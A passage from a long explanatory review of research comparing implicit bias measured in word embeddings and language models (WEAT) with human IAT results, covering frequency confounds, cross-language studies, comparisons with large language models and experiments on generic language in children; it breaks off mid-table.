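The value of d also does not measure how strong the associations in a text are. If we divide all four scores in the example by 100, "programmer" is only 0.0015 closer to "man" than to "woman", but d is still 1.46 because the difference and the standard deviation both shrink a hundredfold. A high d means that the two lists separate cleanly, which can happen even when every association is tiny.

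### Ten tests on web text

Caliskan and colleagues applied the WEAT to GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made embeddings from 840 billion words of web text. They chose IATs that dealt with attitudes across society and had published lists of words. They then repeated the tests on word2vec, another set of embeddings, which came from about 100 billion words of Google News. The effect sizes were as follows:

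| Expected association | Participants | d in people | d in web text | d in news text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from a hiring study | – | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same hiring names, with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words | – | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
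| Male names with career, female names with family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths male, arts female | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science male, arts female | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All ten tests on web text gave statistically significant results in the expected direction, and so did nine of the ten on news text. The exception was the age test, and Caliskan and colleagues attributed this to its small number of names, several of them uncommon in the news.

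The agreement in direction is impressive, since the embedding learned from text alone to associate flowers with pleasant words more than insects. The effect sizes are harder to compare. The career and family test has the smallest effect in people, 0.72, and the largest in web text, 1.81. This doesn't mean the web is two and a half times as biased as the public, because the human figure depends on how much people differ from one another and the web figure on how much words do, and only the web figure has a ceiling of 2. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against a direct comparison because the "subjects" in their tests are words.

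In the hiring study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the names. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues ran the WEAT on names from this study and present the results as support for the idea that implicit bias helps to explain the difference. The results show that the names appear alongside different words on the web, but they don't connect that language to the employers who read the résumés.

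A second kind of test compared the embeddings with employment and census data. For 50 occupations, the researchers measured how much closer each job title was to female words than to male ones, and compared this with women's share of American workers in that job in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 first names that both men and women have, the correlation with the share of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

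The correlation of 0.90 shows that text closely preserves the order of occupations from most male to most female, but not that it gets the proportions right. If an embedding doubled every occupation's distance from gender balance, the correlation would be the same. The figure is therefore compatible with either bias amplification or an accurate record of who does which job.

Caliskan and colleagues also found that the gender associations of occupations in the web and news embeddings correlated at 0.88, so the associations weren't specific to one program. They gave Google Translate as an example of how such associations may affect a product. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", but Google Translate at the time translated two Turkish sentences with that pronoun as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse".

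### Word lists and rare names

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how easily the choice of words can produce a result. With "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words, "door" was more male than "curtain", with an effect size of 2. With "man" and "woman", "door" was more female than "curtain", again with an effect size of 2. When each target list contains only one word, the effect size is always 2 in one direction or the other, however small the difference between the words.

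This is a good reason to distrust tests with one word per list, but it casts less doubt on the original results. Caliskan and colleagues used 6 to 32 words in each target list and took them from earlier psychological studies, so they had little room to pick words that gave the answer they wanted. Longer lists also reduce the influence of any word with several meanings. Their results still depend on the lists, however. In the news embeddings, the same hiring names scored 1.24 with one published set of pleasant and unpleasant words and 0.72 with another.

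IAT results also depend on the examples chosen for each category. Greenwald and colleagues describe an experiment that used nettles, skunkweed and poison ivy as the flowers, and butterflies, grasshoppers and fireflies as the insects. The results differed from those with ordinary examples.

Word frequency is a more serious problem for the WEAT. In the embeddings that Ethayarajh and colleagues analysed, common words tend to have longer vectors than rare ones. Suppose a target word is equally related to two attribute words in the training text, so that the sum of the entry-by-entry products is 6 in both cases. The target's vector has length 5, the rarer attribute word's has length 3 and the more common one's has length 4. The cosine is the sum divided by the product of the two lengths, so it is 6/(5 × 3) = 0.40 for the rarer word and 6/(5 × 4) = 0.30 for the more common one. The target word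 seems more closely related to the rarer attribute word, even though it is equally related to both in the text.

They note that this matters little for gender, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common in most texts, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be so evenly matched. Using a measure that avoids the problem, they found that one popular type of embedding did not, on average, make most words more gendered than they were in the training text, though it did exaggerate the gender of stereotyped words such as "nurse".

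Name frequency also matters. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained general embeddings on tweets from all the areas, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They used the WEAT to measure how strongly Black names, compared with white ones, were associated with unpleasantness. The test at first seemed to work, because areas with more biased tweets also had higher average IAT scores. The correlation was 0.23, and controlling for poverty, education, population and region barely changed it.

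However, accounting for how often Black names appeared in the tweets compared with white names nearly eliminated the link. The figure fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Areas with more racial resentment in surveys had less biased tweets according to the WEAT, which had been a warning sign.

Van Loon and colleagues attribute this result to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name therefore ends up closer to the negative words, even if nobody has written anything bad about people with that name. Black names are rarer in tweets from places where few Black people live, so the WEAT was mostly measuring the size of the Black population.

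This finding should lower our confidence in the race results in the table above. Caliskan and colleagues left out some Black names because they were too rare in the web text, which suggests that some of the names they kept were also uncommon. But the Twitter study does not show that the web results are entirely false, because it compared regions, with much less text for each one, and used a different type of embedding. It also does not cast doubt on the result for flowers and insects. Van Loon and colleagues recommend measuring the frequency of the names and allowing for it, or using embeddings that remove its influence.

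The IAT carries a similar risk. People are slow to sort things from an unfamiliar category, which can make the category look disliked when it is only unfamiliar. Greenwald and colleagues therefore advise against using such categories. They add, citing supporting experiments, that unfamiliar individual examples are fine as long as people can sort them easily. So the objection can be answered better for the IAT than for the WEAT. But if both tests penalise unfamiliar names, they could agree for a reason unrelated to prejudice.

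Word frequency may also distort tests of gender bias. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) measured the gender associations of words in the 2021 English Wikipedia. With one common type of embedding, the most frequent words leaned clearly male. A count-based measure, which compares how often words co-occur with how often they would by chance, showed only a slight male lean at every level of frequency. This comparison alone can't prove that the embeddings are wrong, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Frequent words might really lean male through indirect associations that simple counts miss.

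Another objection is that the WEAT mixes implicit and explicit bias, because text contains both. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) make this argument in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* and try to separate the two by comparing sentences that name a group with sentences that contain typical first names from it. In English Wikipedia and on Twitter, the sentences that named the groups were more positive about African Americans, while those with first names were more positive about European Americans. The division is rough, since a sentence with a first name can also express explicit bias. But the two tests do differ, because the IAT excludes a participant's stated opinions as far as it can, whereas the WEAT measures embeddings trained on stated opinions and passing remarks alike.

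Like the IAT, the WEAT is also a weak predictor of behaviour. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who found no meaningful correlation between the bias that such tests measure in a set of embeddings and the bias of applications that use those embeddings. A company therefore has to test its software directly to learn whether it treats men and women differently.

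## Whether the two measurements agree

In all ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues ran on web text, the bias had the same direction as in people. But the direction can match even when the size of the bias differs greatly. If text and people share their biases, the topics with the strongest bias in text should also have the strongest bias in people.

*Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) compared the two measurements on four of the topics: flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, white and Black names, and young and old people. The WEAT's correlation with the size of the human bias was only 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Four topics are far too few to show whether the measurements agree in general, but larger comparisons cover dozens of topics or languages, or hundreds of language models.

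### Across 95 topics

Bhatia and Walasek mainly used about 200,000 IAT results from Project Implicit, covering 95 pairs such as dogs and cats, gay and straight people, astrology and science, and Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise. They averaged the D scores for each pair and tried to predict the 95 averages. Their results therefore concern differences between topics and don't show whether text can predict one person's score.

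They also left out the WEAT's final division by the spread of the words' scores, because that step made topics hard to compare. This version of the WEAT explained 13% of the variation between topics.

The study's own method also used human ratings of 13,915 common words, on a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). It used regression to find the formula that best predicts a word's rating from the 300 numbers in its embedding. The formula can estimate a rating for any word or phrase that has an embedding. If it gives "science" 6.5 and "astrology" 5.3, for example, the predicted preference for science is the difference, 1.2. These differences explained 26% of the variation, twice as much as the WEAT. Formulas that predicted other emotional qualities, such as anger or surprise, did worse.

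The WEAT's 13% comes from only text and a short list of good and bad words, while the better method's 26% also depends on thousands of human ratings. So the 26% shows that embeddings contain a good deal of information about what people like, but not that text alone reproduces their preferences.

The method also worked much better for IATs that showed participants words than for those that showed pictures, explaining 55% of the variation in the first group but only 12% in the second. It got the direction wrong for two of the picture tests, Pepsi versus Coke and old versus young people. Bhatia and Walasek suspect that "coke" caused errors because it also means a drug and a fuel, and that "old people" is too rare a phrase to have a reliable embedding. When they added words that participants had suggested for the pictures, the overall figure rose from 26% to 32%, so poor word choice was probably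 part of the problem.

Another possible explanation is that people sort words partly by remembering which words go together, as Lynott and colleagues proposed. If so, a word-based IAT should match text better than a picture-based one, even with perfect embeddings. The 95 tests can't separate these explanations, because the picture tests cover different topics from the word tests. Separating them would require testing the same topics in both forms.

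### What people say when asked

Text predicted people's stated attitudes less well. Project Implicit had 11 such measures, including how much participants liked each thing and how they thought their culture regarded it. Text predicted the measure about culture best, at 13%, and only three of the 11 had a statistically significant link with the text-based ratings.

Bhatia and Walasek also report that text predicts IAT results better than any single question does, but only by a tiny margin, with 26% for their method against 24% for a question about which of the two things the participant preferred. It is more impressive that the two together explained 41%. Combining them would have added nothing if they carried the same information, and would have brought the total to 50% if they had nothing in common. So most of the information that text provides about IAT results is missing from people's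 stated preferences.

Bhatia and Walasek then used factor analysis, a method that sorts measures into groups that vary together. The nine measures of personal opinion formed one group, the two about other people's opinions formed another, and the IAT and text-based ratings formed a third. They call this "unequivocal evidence" that text tracks implicit attitudes. That is too strong, because the third group shows only that its two measures resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, and a correlation of 0.51 had already shown a moderate resemblance.

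They found that text predicted the IAT best on topics where people feel cultural pressure to think a certain way. This fits the theory that the IAT reflects a culture's attitudes more than the participant's own. Nosek and Hansen tested that theory in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, using 158 samples and 107,709 people. IAT scores were related to what participants knew about their culture's attitudes, but the participants' own stated attitudes accounted for the relationship. This suggests that the IAT does not measure only cultural knowledge.

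The two findings can be reconciled if, as Nosek and Hansen suggest, people can't directly observe the associations they have formed by living in a culture. Asking people which views are common in their culture would then be a poor way to measure those associations, and analyzing text could be a better one.

*Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, a paper on racial bias, cites other research, including 2019 work by Kurdi and colleagues, that found "striking similarities" between the biases measured in text and those measured by timed tests. It also cites similar results for online images.

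### Across languages

Bias measured in text might match bias measured in people across topics simply because nearly everyone prefers some things to others, both in writing and in person. Comparing a single bias across many languages avoids this problem, because the question is then why that bias is stronger in some places than in others.

Psychologists compared the two measurements using career and family IAT results from 657,335 people in 39 countries. They adjusted the scores for participants' age and gender and for the order of the blocks, and matched each country with its most widely spoken language. They then measured how closely each language's embeddings linked men with careers and women with family. The correlation between these associations and the IAT scores was 0.48 for embeddings trained on Wikipedia in 25 languages and 0.50 for embeddings trained on film and television subtitles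 in 20 languages.

These are moderate correlations from a small number of languages, and the true value for Wikipedia could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.74. Participants had also said how strongly they associated each sex with careers and family. The correlation between text and these answers was 0.34 for Wikipedia and −0.08 for subtitles, and neither was statistically significant. As in the study of 95 topics, text agreed better with the IAT than with stated views, but with so few languages, the two Wikipedia correlations (0.48 for the IAT and 0.34 for stated views) are too close to show a real difference.

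All participants took the IAT in English, wherever they lived. This probably made a link with their own language harder to detect, since they weren't sorting words from that language. It also limits the results to people who know English, who may not be typical of their countries.

The researchers also looked at job titles. Some languages have many pairs like "waiter" and "waitress", while others mostly use one word for both sexes. Speakers of languages with more of these pairs had stronger implicit bias (a correlation of 0.57). This is useful evidence because vocabulary changes slowly. A Spanish writer who wants more men to become nurses still has to choose between "enfermero" and "enfermera", so Spanish speakers' current attitudes can't fully explain why the language has both words.

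Grammatical gender, however, made no detectable difference. Speakers of the 12 languages that have it were about as biased as speakers of the 13 that don't. Embeddings do reflect it. *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages* examined 26 languages and found that nouns for objects were closer to "male" or "female" words according to their grammatical gender. "Spoon", for example, is masculine in Italian and feminine in Spanish. So people don't seem to turn every gender pattern in their language into a social bias, although how they think of objects may have little to do with how they think of working mothers.

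The 25 languages are also not independent of one another. Danish, Swedish and Norwegian count as three of them, but their speakers share much of their history and culture. A few regional differences could therefore produce a correlation that appears to rest on 25 separate pieces of evidence.

A comparison of British and American English reduces this problem, since the two groups share a language and much of their culture. The study stated its prediction in advance and tested it on 31 topics with 27,045 participants. Associations that were stronger in one country's English also tended to be stronger among participants from that country. The result was statistically significant, but the correlation between the two sets of differences was only about 0.3, so text explained roughly a tenth of the variation in how the two groups differed.

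### Two centuries of books and 53 other languages

*Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) compared the attitudes of about 100,000 English-speaking Americans with a much wider range of text. It covered 55 topics, such as rich and poor people, dogs and cats, and love and money. Embeddings from contemporary English were strongly related to IAT results but not to stated attitudes. The relationship with the IAT also held for English books going back 200 years and for most of 53 other languages.

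Finding the same relationship in so many places weakens, in one respect, the case that language shapes attitudes. Most Americans have never read a book from the 1820s, and hardly any have read much in more than one or two of the 53 languages, so reading those texts can't explain why their attitudes match them. More likely, people in many times and places have had similar preferences and have written accordingly. Modern English could still pass those preferences on to Americans, but the correlation with English text isn't good evidence that it does, since a similar correlation appears where direct influence is impossible.

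Differences between languages would be more informative. In *New research finds biases encoded in language across cultures and history*, a press release from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Charlesworth says that the correlation appeared in some languages but not others, and that social and cultural factors may explain why. The press release also stresses that the study was correlational.

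Historical text has another limitation. The IAT dates from 1998, so researchers can compare old books only with the attitudes of people alive now, or with other records such as the census. Embeddings trained on American text from successive decades of the twentieth century follow the changing share of women in different occupations. This shows that text responds to social change, but not what people in 1920 would have scored on an IAT.

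Researchers disagree about how far to trust these measurements. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which biases in text changed along with real-world discrimination, and concludes that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates. *Associations measured stereotypes conveyed* (Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has properly demonstrated the link between the associations in embeddings and what human readers perceive in the text. A correlation with the census or the IAT doesn't demonstrate that link, because an embedding could record a pattern that readers never notice or absorb.

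### Small models and large ones

Most of these comparisons use only one or two types of embedding. *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues) compared 675 variants of 25 language models, from simple word counts to Llama and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters. The human data came from 802,070 British and American participants who took the career and family IAT between 2005 and 2021.

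Porshnev and colleagues predicted response times instead of D scores. If a model places "Rebecca" closer to "family" than to "career", people should sort "Rebecca" faster when women's names share a key with family words. The researchers averaged the response times for each combination of words in each version of the task, then tested whether people took longer when the words were farther apart in the model.

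The strongest correlation, 0.66, came from Llama 2 7B, one of the smaller large language models. But an embedding with only 100 numbers per word, trained on British television subtitles, reached 0.60. The embedding improved predictions based on country, word length and word frequency slightly more than Llama 2 7B did. Nine of the ten models that improved these predictions most were small ones trained on subtitles.

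The subtitles contained about 200 million words, a tenth as many as a collection of British web pages, but generally matched people's associations better. Porshnev and colleagues suggest that the quality of text can matter more than the quantity. Subtitles are also closer to everyday speech than most web pages, which may explain the better match, though the study didn't test this.

Simple models can do well because much of the bias is easy to find. In *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* (2025), Apsel and Jones looked for the biases from the ten original WEAT comparisons in about 67 million words of web text. Nine of the ten appeared in counts of which words occur near each other, while only five of the ten appeared in a measure of which words share the same neighbours. The one bias missing from the counts, a link between mental illness and being temporary, did appear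 in the shared-neighbour measure.

Apsel and Jones also found that the career and family result came mainly from women's names. Men's names appeared about equally with career and family words, while women's names appeared more often with family words. The IAT and the WEAT both reduce four categories to one score, so two sources can produce the same score from different associations.

### Why the large models' correlations run backwards

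The 0.66 for Llama 2 is an absolute value. When words were farther apart, people were slower for most of the small models, as expected, but faster for the large models. The large models therefore predict response times fairly well, but in the opposite direction to what the theory requires.

Training the large models to avoid stereotypes may have reversed some associations. Porshnev and colleagues reject this as the main reason, because GloVe, which has had no such training, shows the same reversal.

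They put more weight on the difference between names and common nouns. The IAT uses both, and people sort names like "Rebecca" faster than words like "business". Large models also distinguish names from common nouns, much more than small models do, so they can predict response times partly by telling the two apart, which requires no stereotype.

This helps to explain why the correlations are strong, but not why they are negative. According to Porshnev and colleagues, names have shorter response times than common nouns and, in the large models, smaller distances. Suppose names average 700 milliseconds and a distance of 0.6, and common nouns average 800 milliseconds and a distance of 0.8. Greater distance then goes with slower responses, so the difference between names and nouns should push the correlation in the expected, positive direction. The negative correlations remain unexplained.

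The 0.66 is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 shares people's bias. It is also the best result from 675 attempts. To guard against chance, Porshnev and colleagues repeated the analysis on the other half of their participants and got almost identical results. Because both halves sorted the same words, this check shows that the average response times were stable, but not that the same models would do as well with a new list of names.

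### Giving people and models the same task

Response times and distances between words are very different measurements, so some researchers have given people and chat models the same task. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses a large collection of free associations. People wrote the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 words, and three older models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku) were given the same task.

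Abramski and colleagues turned each set of answers into a network, with stronger links between words that came up together more often. They then gave one word, such as "woman", a starting amount of activation. At each step, a word kept half its activation and passed the rest to its neighbours, with more going through the stronger links. If "doctor" ended up with 0.3 when they started from "man" but 0.2 when they started from "woman", the network linked "doctor" more closely with "man".

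People and all three models showed gender stereotypes, and people's were the strongest. On other subjects, the agreement broke down:

- In the human network, "Muslim" had relatively negative associations and "Buddhist" positive ones. In the models, "Muslim" was more positive and "Buddhist" less so.
- "African" had relatively negative associations in people and in all three models.
- People showed almost no difference between sexual orientations, but the models did.
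- People associated trust more with Democrats, while all three models associated it more with Republicans. Llama 3 was the reverse of people on all eight of the emotions tested.

Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some biases, which could explain the result for Muslims. They didn't test this, and overcorrection would not obviously explain why the models associated trust with Republicans. Whatever the cause, agreement on gender does not reliably predict agreement on religion or politics.

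In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that mixes in words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English, among others. Dutch people associate it with young people from migrant families.

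In one task, 40 people matched Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names such as Mohamed and Thomas. On a scale where 1 is completely stereotypical and 0 is neutral, they averaged 0.84. In a longer version of the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80 and Qwen3-30B only 0.05. People's average was close to those of Claude and GPT-5.1, but they reached it differently. In 100 of 160 attempts, people gave every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other, probably because they had noticed the two categories and applied a rule. The models' answers varied from word to word.

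In another task, 83 people and seven models rated both ways of speaking on six scales from 0 to 100. For each way of speaking, the correlation between people's ratings and a model's ranged from 0.37 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.94 for GPT-5.1. For the difference in ratings between the two ways of speaking, the correlation ranged from −0.54 to 0.71. With only six scales, these figures are unstable, but the second, lower range matters because a bias is a difference in how someone treats two groups.

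The average differences on two of the scales show where people and models part ways. Positive numbers mean that the rater linked Straattaal more with a migration background, or judged it more negatively, than standard Dutch:

| | Linked with migration background | Judged more negatively |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44 | 12 |
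| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B | −18 | −10 |

Most of the models reproduced the stereotype about who speaks Straattaal, but not the strength of people's dislike of it. Part of this gap arose because Oldenhof and colleagues told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker in a third of the prompts, which made its judgements much more favourable. Still, the table shows why stereotypes and attitudes need separate comparisons, since a model can match people closely on one and not on the other.

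### When something else drives both

Even a perfect correlation would not show whether text influences people, people influence text, or a third variable influences both. In the tweets that van Loon and colleagues analysed, the third variable was the frequency of Black names. Controlling instead for the share of Black residents roughly halved the link between bias in the tweets and IAT scores, to 0.12, but it remained statistically significant. A misleading link can therefore remain even when researchers control for something close to the real cause.

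In that case, the third variable distorted the measurement of text, but a third variable can also be a real feature of society, such as the age of its population. In the comparison of 25 languages, countries with older populations had stronger implicit bias, even after the researchers adjusted for each participant's own age. The correlation was 0.61, higher than the 0.48 for Wikipedia text. If older populations also write more traditional text, age could produce some of the agreement between text and people.

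We can estimate how much. The correlation between a country's median age and the bias in its Wikipedia text was 0.25. The standard formula for holding a third variable constant gives:

(0.48 − 0.61 × 0.25) / √((1 − 0.61²) × (1 − 0.25²)) = 0.43

So age explains only a little of the agreement. The share of women among science and engineering graduates matters more in the subtitle data. By the same formula, holding it constant reduces the correlation between subtitles and people from 0.50 to about 0.29, though it reduces the Wikipedia figure only from 0.48 to about 0.46. (These are rough estimates, because some countries lacked data.)

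The figure of 0.29 is not necessarily the true effect of language. If stereotypes in language discourage women from studying science, and people then notice how few women do, the share of women graduates is part of how language influences people, and holding it constant would hide some of that influence. But if women's education shapes both what people write and what they think, the share should be held constant. The correlations are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which is right.

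People's conscious beliefs are another possible third variable. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* points out that these beliefs may guide both what people write and how they respond on an IAT.

Matching people with the text they read still doesn't show that the text shaped their attitudes. Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019), in *Are You What You Read?*, built an IAT about immigration from the word patterns on the websites of the Daily Mail, which is typically against immigration, and the Guardian, which typically favours it. They gave the test to readers of both papers. This is much closer to real exposure than comparing Americans with text in 53 foreign languages, but someone who already dislikes immigration may choose the Daily Mail for that reason.

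Knowing whether text or attitudes changed first would help to separate these explanations. If the associations in a country's text changed before its IAT scores did, it would be harder to argue that text merely reflects attitudes. Testing bilingual people in both languages would also help. If the same person showed a stronger bias in the language with the stronger associations, differences between countries or between newspaper readers could not explain it.

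## Whether words and pictures cause bias in people

Three kinds of evidence could show whether language causes bias in people or only reflects it: changes over time, tests of bilingual people in each of their languages, and experiments in which researchers decide what people read, hear or see.

### Which changes first

There is little good evidence on whether changes in language come before changes in bias, and it is hard to get. For example, the average IAT preference for straight over gay people has fallen since 2007. Even if newspapers and television had begun to talk about gay people differently a few years earlier, laws changed over the same period, and many people learned that a friend or relative was gay. We couldn't use the order of events alone to separate the effect of language from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

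Studies of individual readers come a little closer to showing that words cause bias. Lynott and colleagues cite work by Arendt, who measured how negative news coverage of the European Union was and found that people who read more of the negative coverage developed more negative implicit associations with the EU. But people choose what they read, so the coverage may not have caused those associations.

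### The same person in two languages

Ogunnaike, Dunham and Banaji (2010), in *The language of implicit preferences*, gave people the same IAT in two languages, minutes apart. In Morocco, participants fluent in Arabic and French sorted Moroccan names such as Hassan and Fatima, French names such as Pierre and Monique, and good and bad words. They preferred the Moroccan names when tested in Arabic, with an average D score of 0.37, but showed practically no preference in French, with an average of 0.03. The effect size for the difference was 0.81, which is large by the usual standards.

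A second experiment tested Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States, most of them Hispanic. They slightly preferred Hispanic names when tested in Spanish (0.15) and had no reliable preference when tested in English (−0.09). The difference between the two languages had an effect size of 0.63. According to PsyPost's *A person's language may influence how he thinks about other people*, Danziger and Ward found a similar pattern in Arab Israelis, who favoured Arab over Jewish names much more strongly in Arabic than in Hebrew.

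Both samples in the 2010 paper were small, and Ogunnaike and colleagues could use results from only 39 of 59 Moroccans and 38 of 69 Americans. Power cuts, sandstorms and other natural events, which were unrelated to participants' attitudes, interrupted 12 of the Moroccan tests. Still, the language of the test probably did change the result, because the order of the languages varied between participants and each person's results in one language were compared with their own results in the other.

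That does not show that people learned their attitudes from the language. Ogunnaike and colleagues attribute the effect to "associations residing within the language itself", partly because it did not correlate with how much participants said they liked each language or its speakers. But fewer than 30 of the Moroccans answered those questions, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The researchers also didn't measure the associations that Moroccan and French names have in Arabic or French text.

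Arabic might instead remind people of home, and French of school or government offices. The language would then bring out attitudes that people had learned in other ways. Danziger describes his finding this way, with language as a cue for "different selves".

Alternatively, people may simply react less strongly in a second language, whatever the topic. In a master's thesis, Antonov tested 184 English-Spanish bilinguals from two groups that differed in social status. Both groups showed more bias in their native language. A weaker reaction in a second language could explain why the averages in French and English were so close to zero in the earlier experiments. If French carried its own pro-French associations, the Moroccan participants might have preferred French names when tested in French, though opposing associations could also have cancelled each other out.

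Childhood language may affect implicit attitudes more than the language of the test does. *First Language Effect in Implicit Social Cognition* (Morehouse, Banaji and Lehr, 2019) found, across three experiments with 513 bilinguals, that implicit attitudes aligned with the language people had learned earliest. But a child's first language also goes with a particular family and neighbourhood, which could also explain the result.

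All these studies measure people's views of the speakers of the languages used in the test, so the explanations are hard to separate. It would be better to test how people associate women with family, using participants whose second language links the two more strongly than their first.

### What children learn from "Zarpies eat flowers"

Unlike these comparisons, experiments can test whether words cause bias, because the researcher chooses what each person hears. Many use generic statements, which describe a category as a whole ("girls like pink") rather than one member ("this girl likes pink"). Children already have ideas about girls, so researchers invented a people called Zarpies.

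*How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A child looks through a 16-page picture book in which each page shows one Zarpie with an unusual trait, such as a fear of ladybugs. All the children see the same pictures, but some hear "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" and others hear "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Afterwards the researchers ask, for example, whether a child born to a Zarpie but adopted by someone else would grow up to behave like its birth mother or its adoptive mother.

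In the 2012 version by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek, hearing generic statements made both adults and children aged three and four more essentialist in their answers, meaning more likely to think that Zarpies are born that way and would stay that way wherever they grew up. *Does It Matter How We Speak About Social Kinds?* (Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes, 2021) repeated the test online with 204 children aged four and a half to eight, following a plan registered in advance. Generic language again increased the belief that the traits came from something inside Zarpies. According to Rhodes and colleagues, such effects last for at least several days.

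Beliefs can also affect how people speak. When the 2012 experimenters led parents to think of Zarpies in essentialist terms, the parents more than doubled their use of generic statements about Zarpies when talking to their children. Speaking this way can in turn pass the belief on.

What a sentence says about a group seems to matter surprisingly little to children. In one experiment, some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are born with it, and others heard that they are taught to paint it. Both sets of children later saw Zarpies as more fixed and more alike than children who heard the same explanations about one Zarpie at a time. Rhodes and colleagues think this is because children assume that speakers choose their words on purpose. A parent who says "boys play baseball" could have said "kids play baseball", so the choice of "boys" implies that boys are a distinct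 kind of person, whatever the rest of the sentence says about them.

Well-meant generic statements about gender might backfire. In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026) recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their children, aged three to five. Children whose parents used more generic statements held more gender stereotypes, even when the statements were neutral or went against the stereotype, like "Girls are good at soccer too!" The researchers suggest praising a particular girl instead. The advice is sensible, but the study doesn't establish that generic statements cause stereotyping, because the parents weren't assigned to speak in a certain way. Parents who often sort people into boys and girls in conversation may also do so when buying toys, and that could contribute to their children's stereotypes.

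Researchers dispute how much of this is specific to generic statements. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, reviews the evidence against the standard view. They accept that generic statements can make people essentialise, and cite earlier studies that found this, including one by Cimpian and Markman on familiar groups. But most experiments compared statements about "Zarpies" only with statements about "this Zarpie". In 2021, Hoicka and colleagues also tested "most Zarpies". Children and adults who heard either "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" or "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees" expected a new Zarpie to do so too. Neither statement made them think that a Zarpie child would sleep in tall trees if it grew up somewhere else.

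Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, reached a similar conclusion with 240 American children. After hearing generic statements, children of all ages thought the traits were more than accidental. Four- and five-year-olds attributed the traits to upbringing, while the explanations of six- to nine-year-olds depended on whether the trait was biological or cultural.

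The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether children come to believe that a group's members share an inborn nature. Both find that children extend what they hear to new members of the group, and that is enough for a stereotype. A child who thinks all Zarpies learn to sleep in trees will still expect a new Zarpie to sleep in one.

It is less clear how much such sentences contribute to children's everyday stereotypes. The book is the child's only source of information about Zarpies, so nothing competes with what it says. *Generics revisited* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that, in children's books and caregivers' speech, generic statements were no more likely for social groups than for man-made objects. If adults used generic statements to mark social groups as special, we might expect such statements to be more common for those groups.

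These experiments are the clearest evidence that language can cause a stereotype. They are also hard to explain if people learn stereotypes from word statistics. "Zarpies love to eat flowers" and "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers" contain the same word pairings. Before counting words, researchers often reduce them to their basic forms and remove very common ones such as "this" and "to", which would leave both sentences as roughly "Zarpie love eat flower". A program that then counted pairings would learn the same thing from both books, but the children learned different things from them.

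### Neutral words in bad company

Better evidence about pairings comes from neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, Hauser and Schwarz used eight such verbs. "Gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide" usually come before good things, while "cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle" usually come before bad ones.

They showed a verb for a fifth of a second, followed by a word or picture that the participant had to classify as good or bad. If "cause" has picked up a negative tone, it should speed up the response to a picture of a cockroach and slow down the response to a kitten. These are the average times, in milliseconds, from the picture version, which 89 students took:

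| Verb shown first | Good picture | Bad picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly good, such as "comfort" | 567 | 612 |
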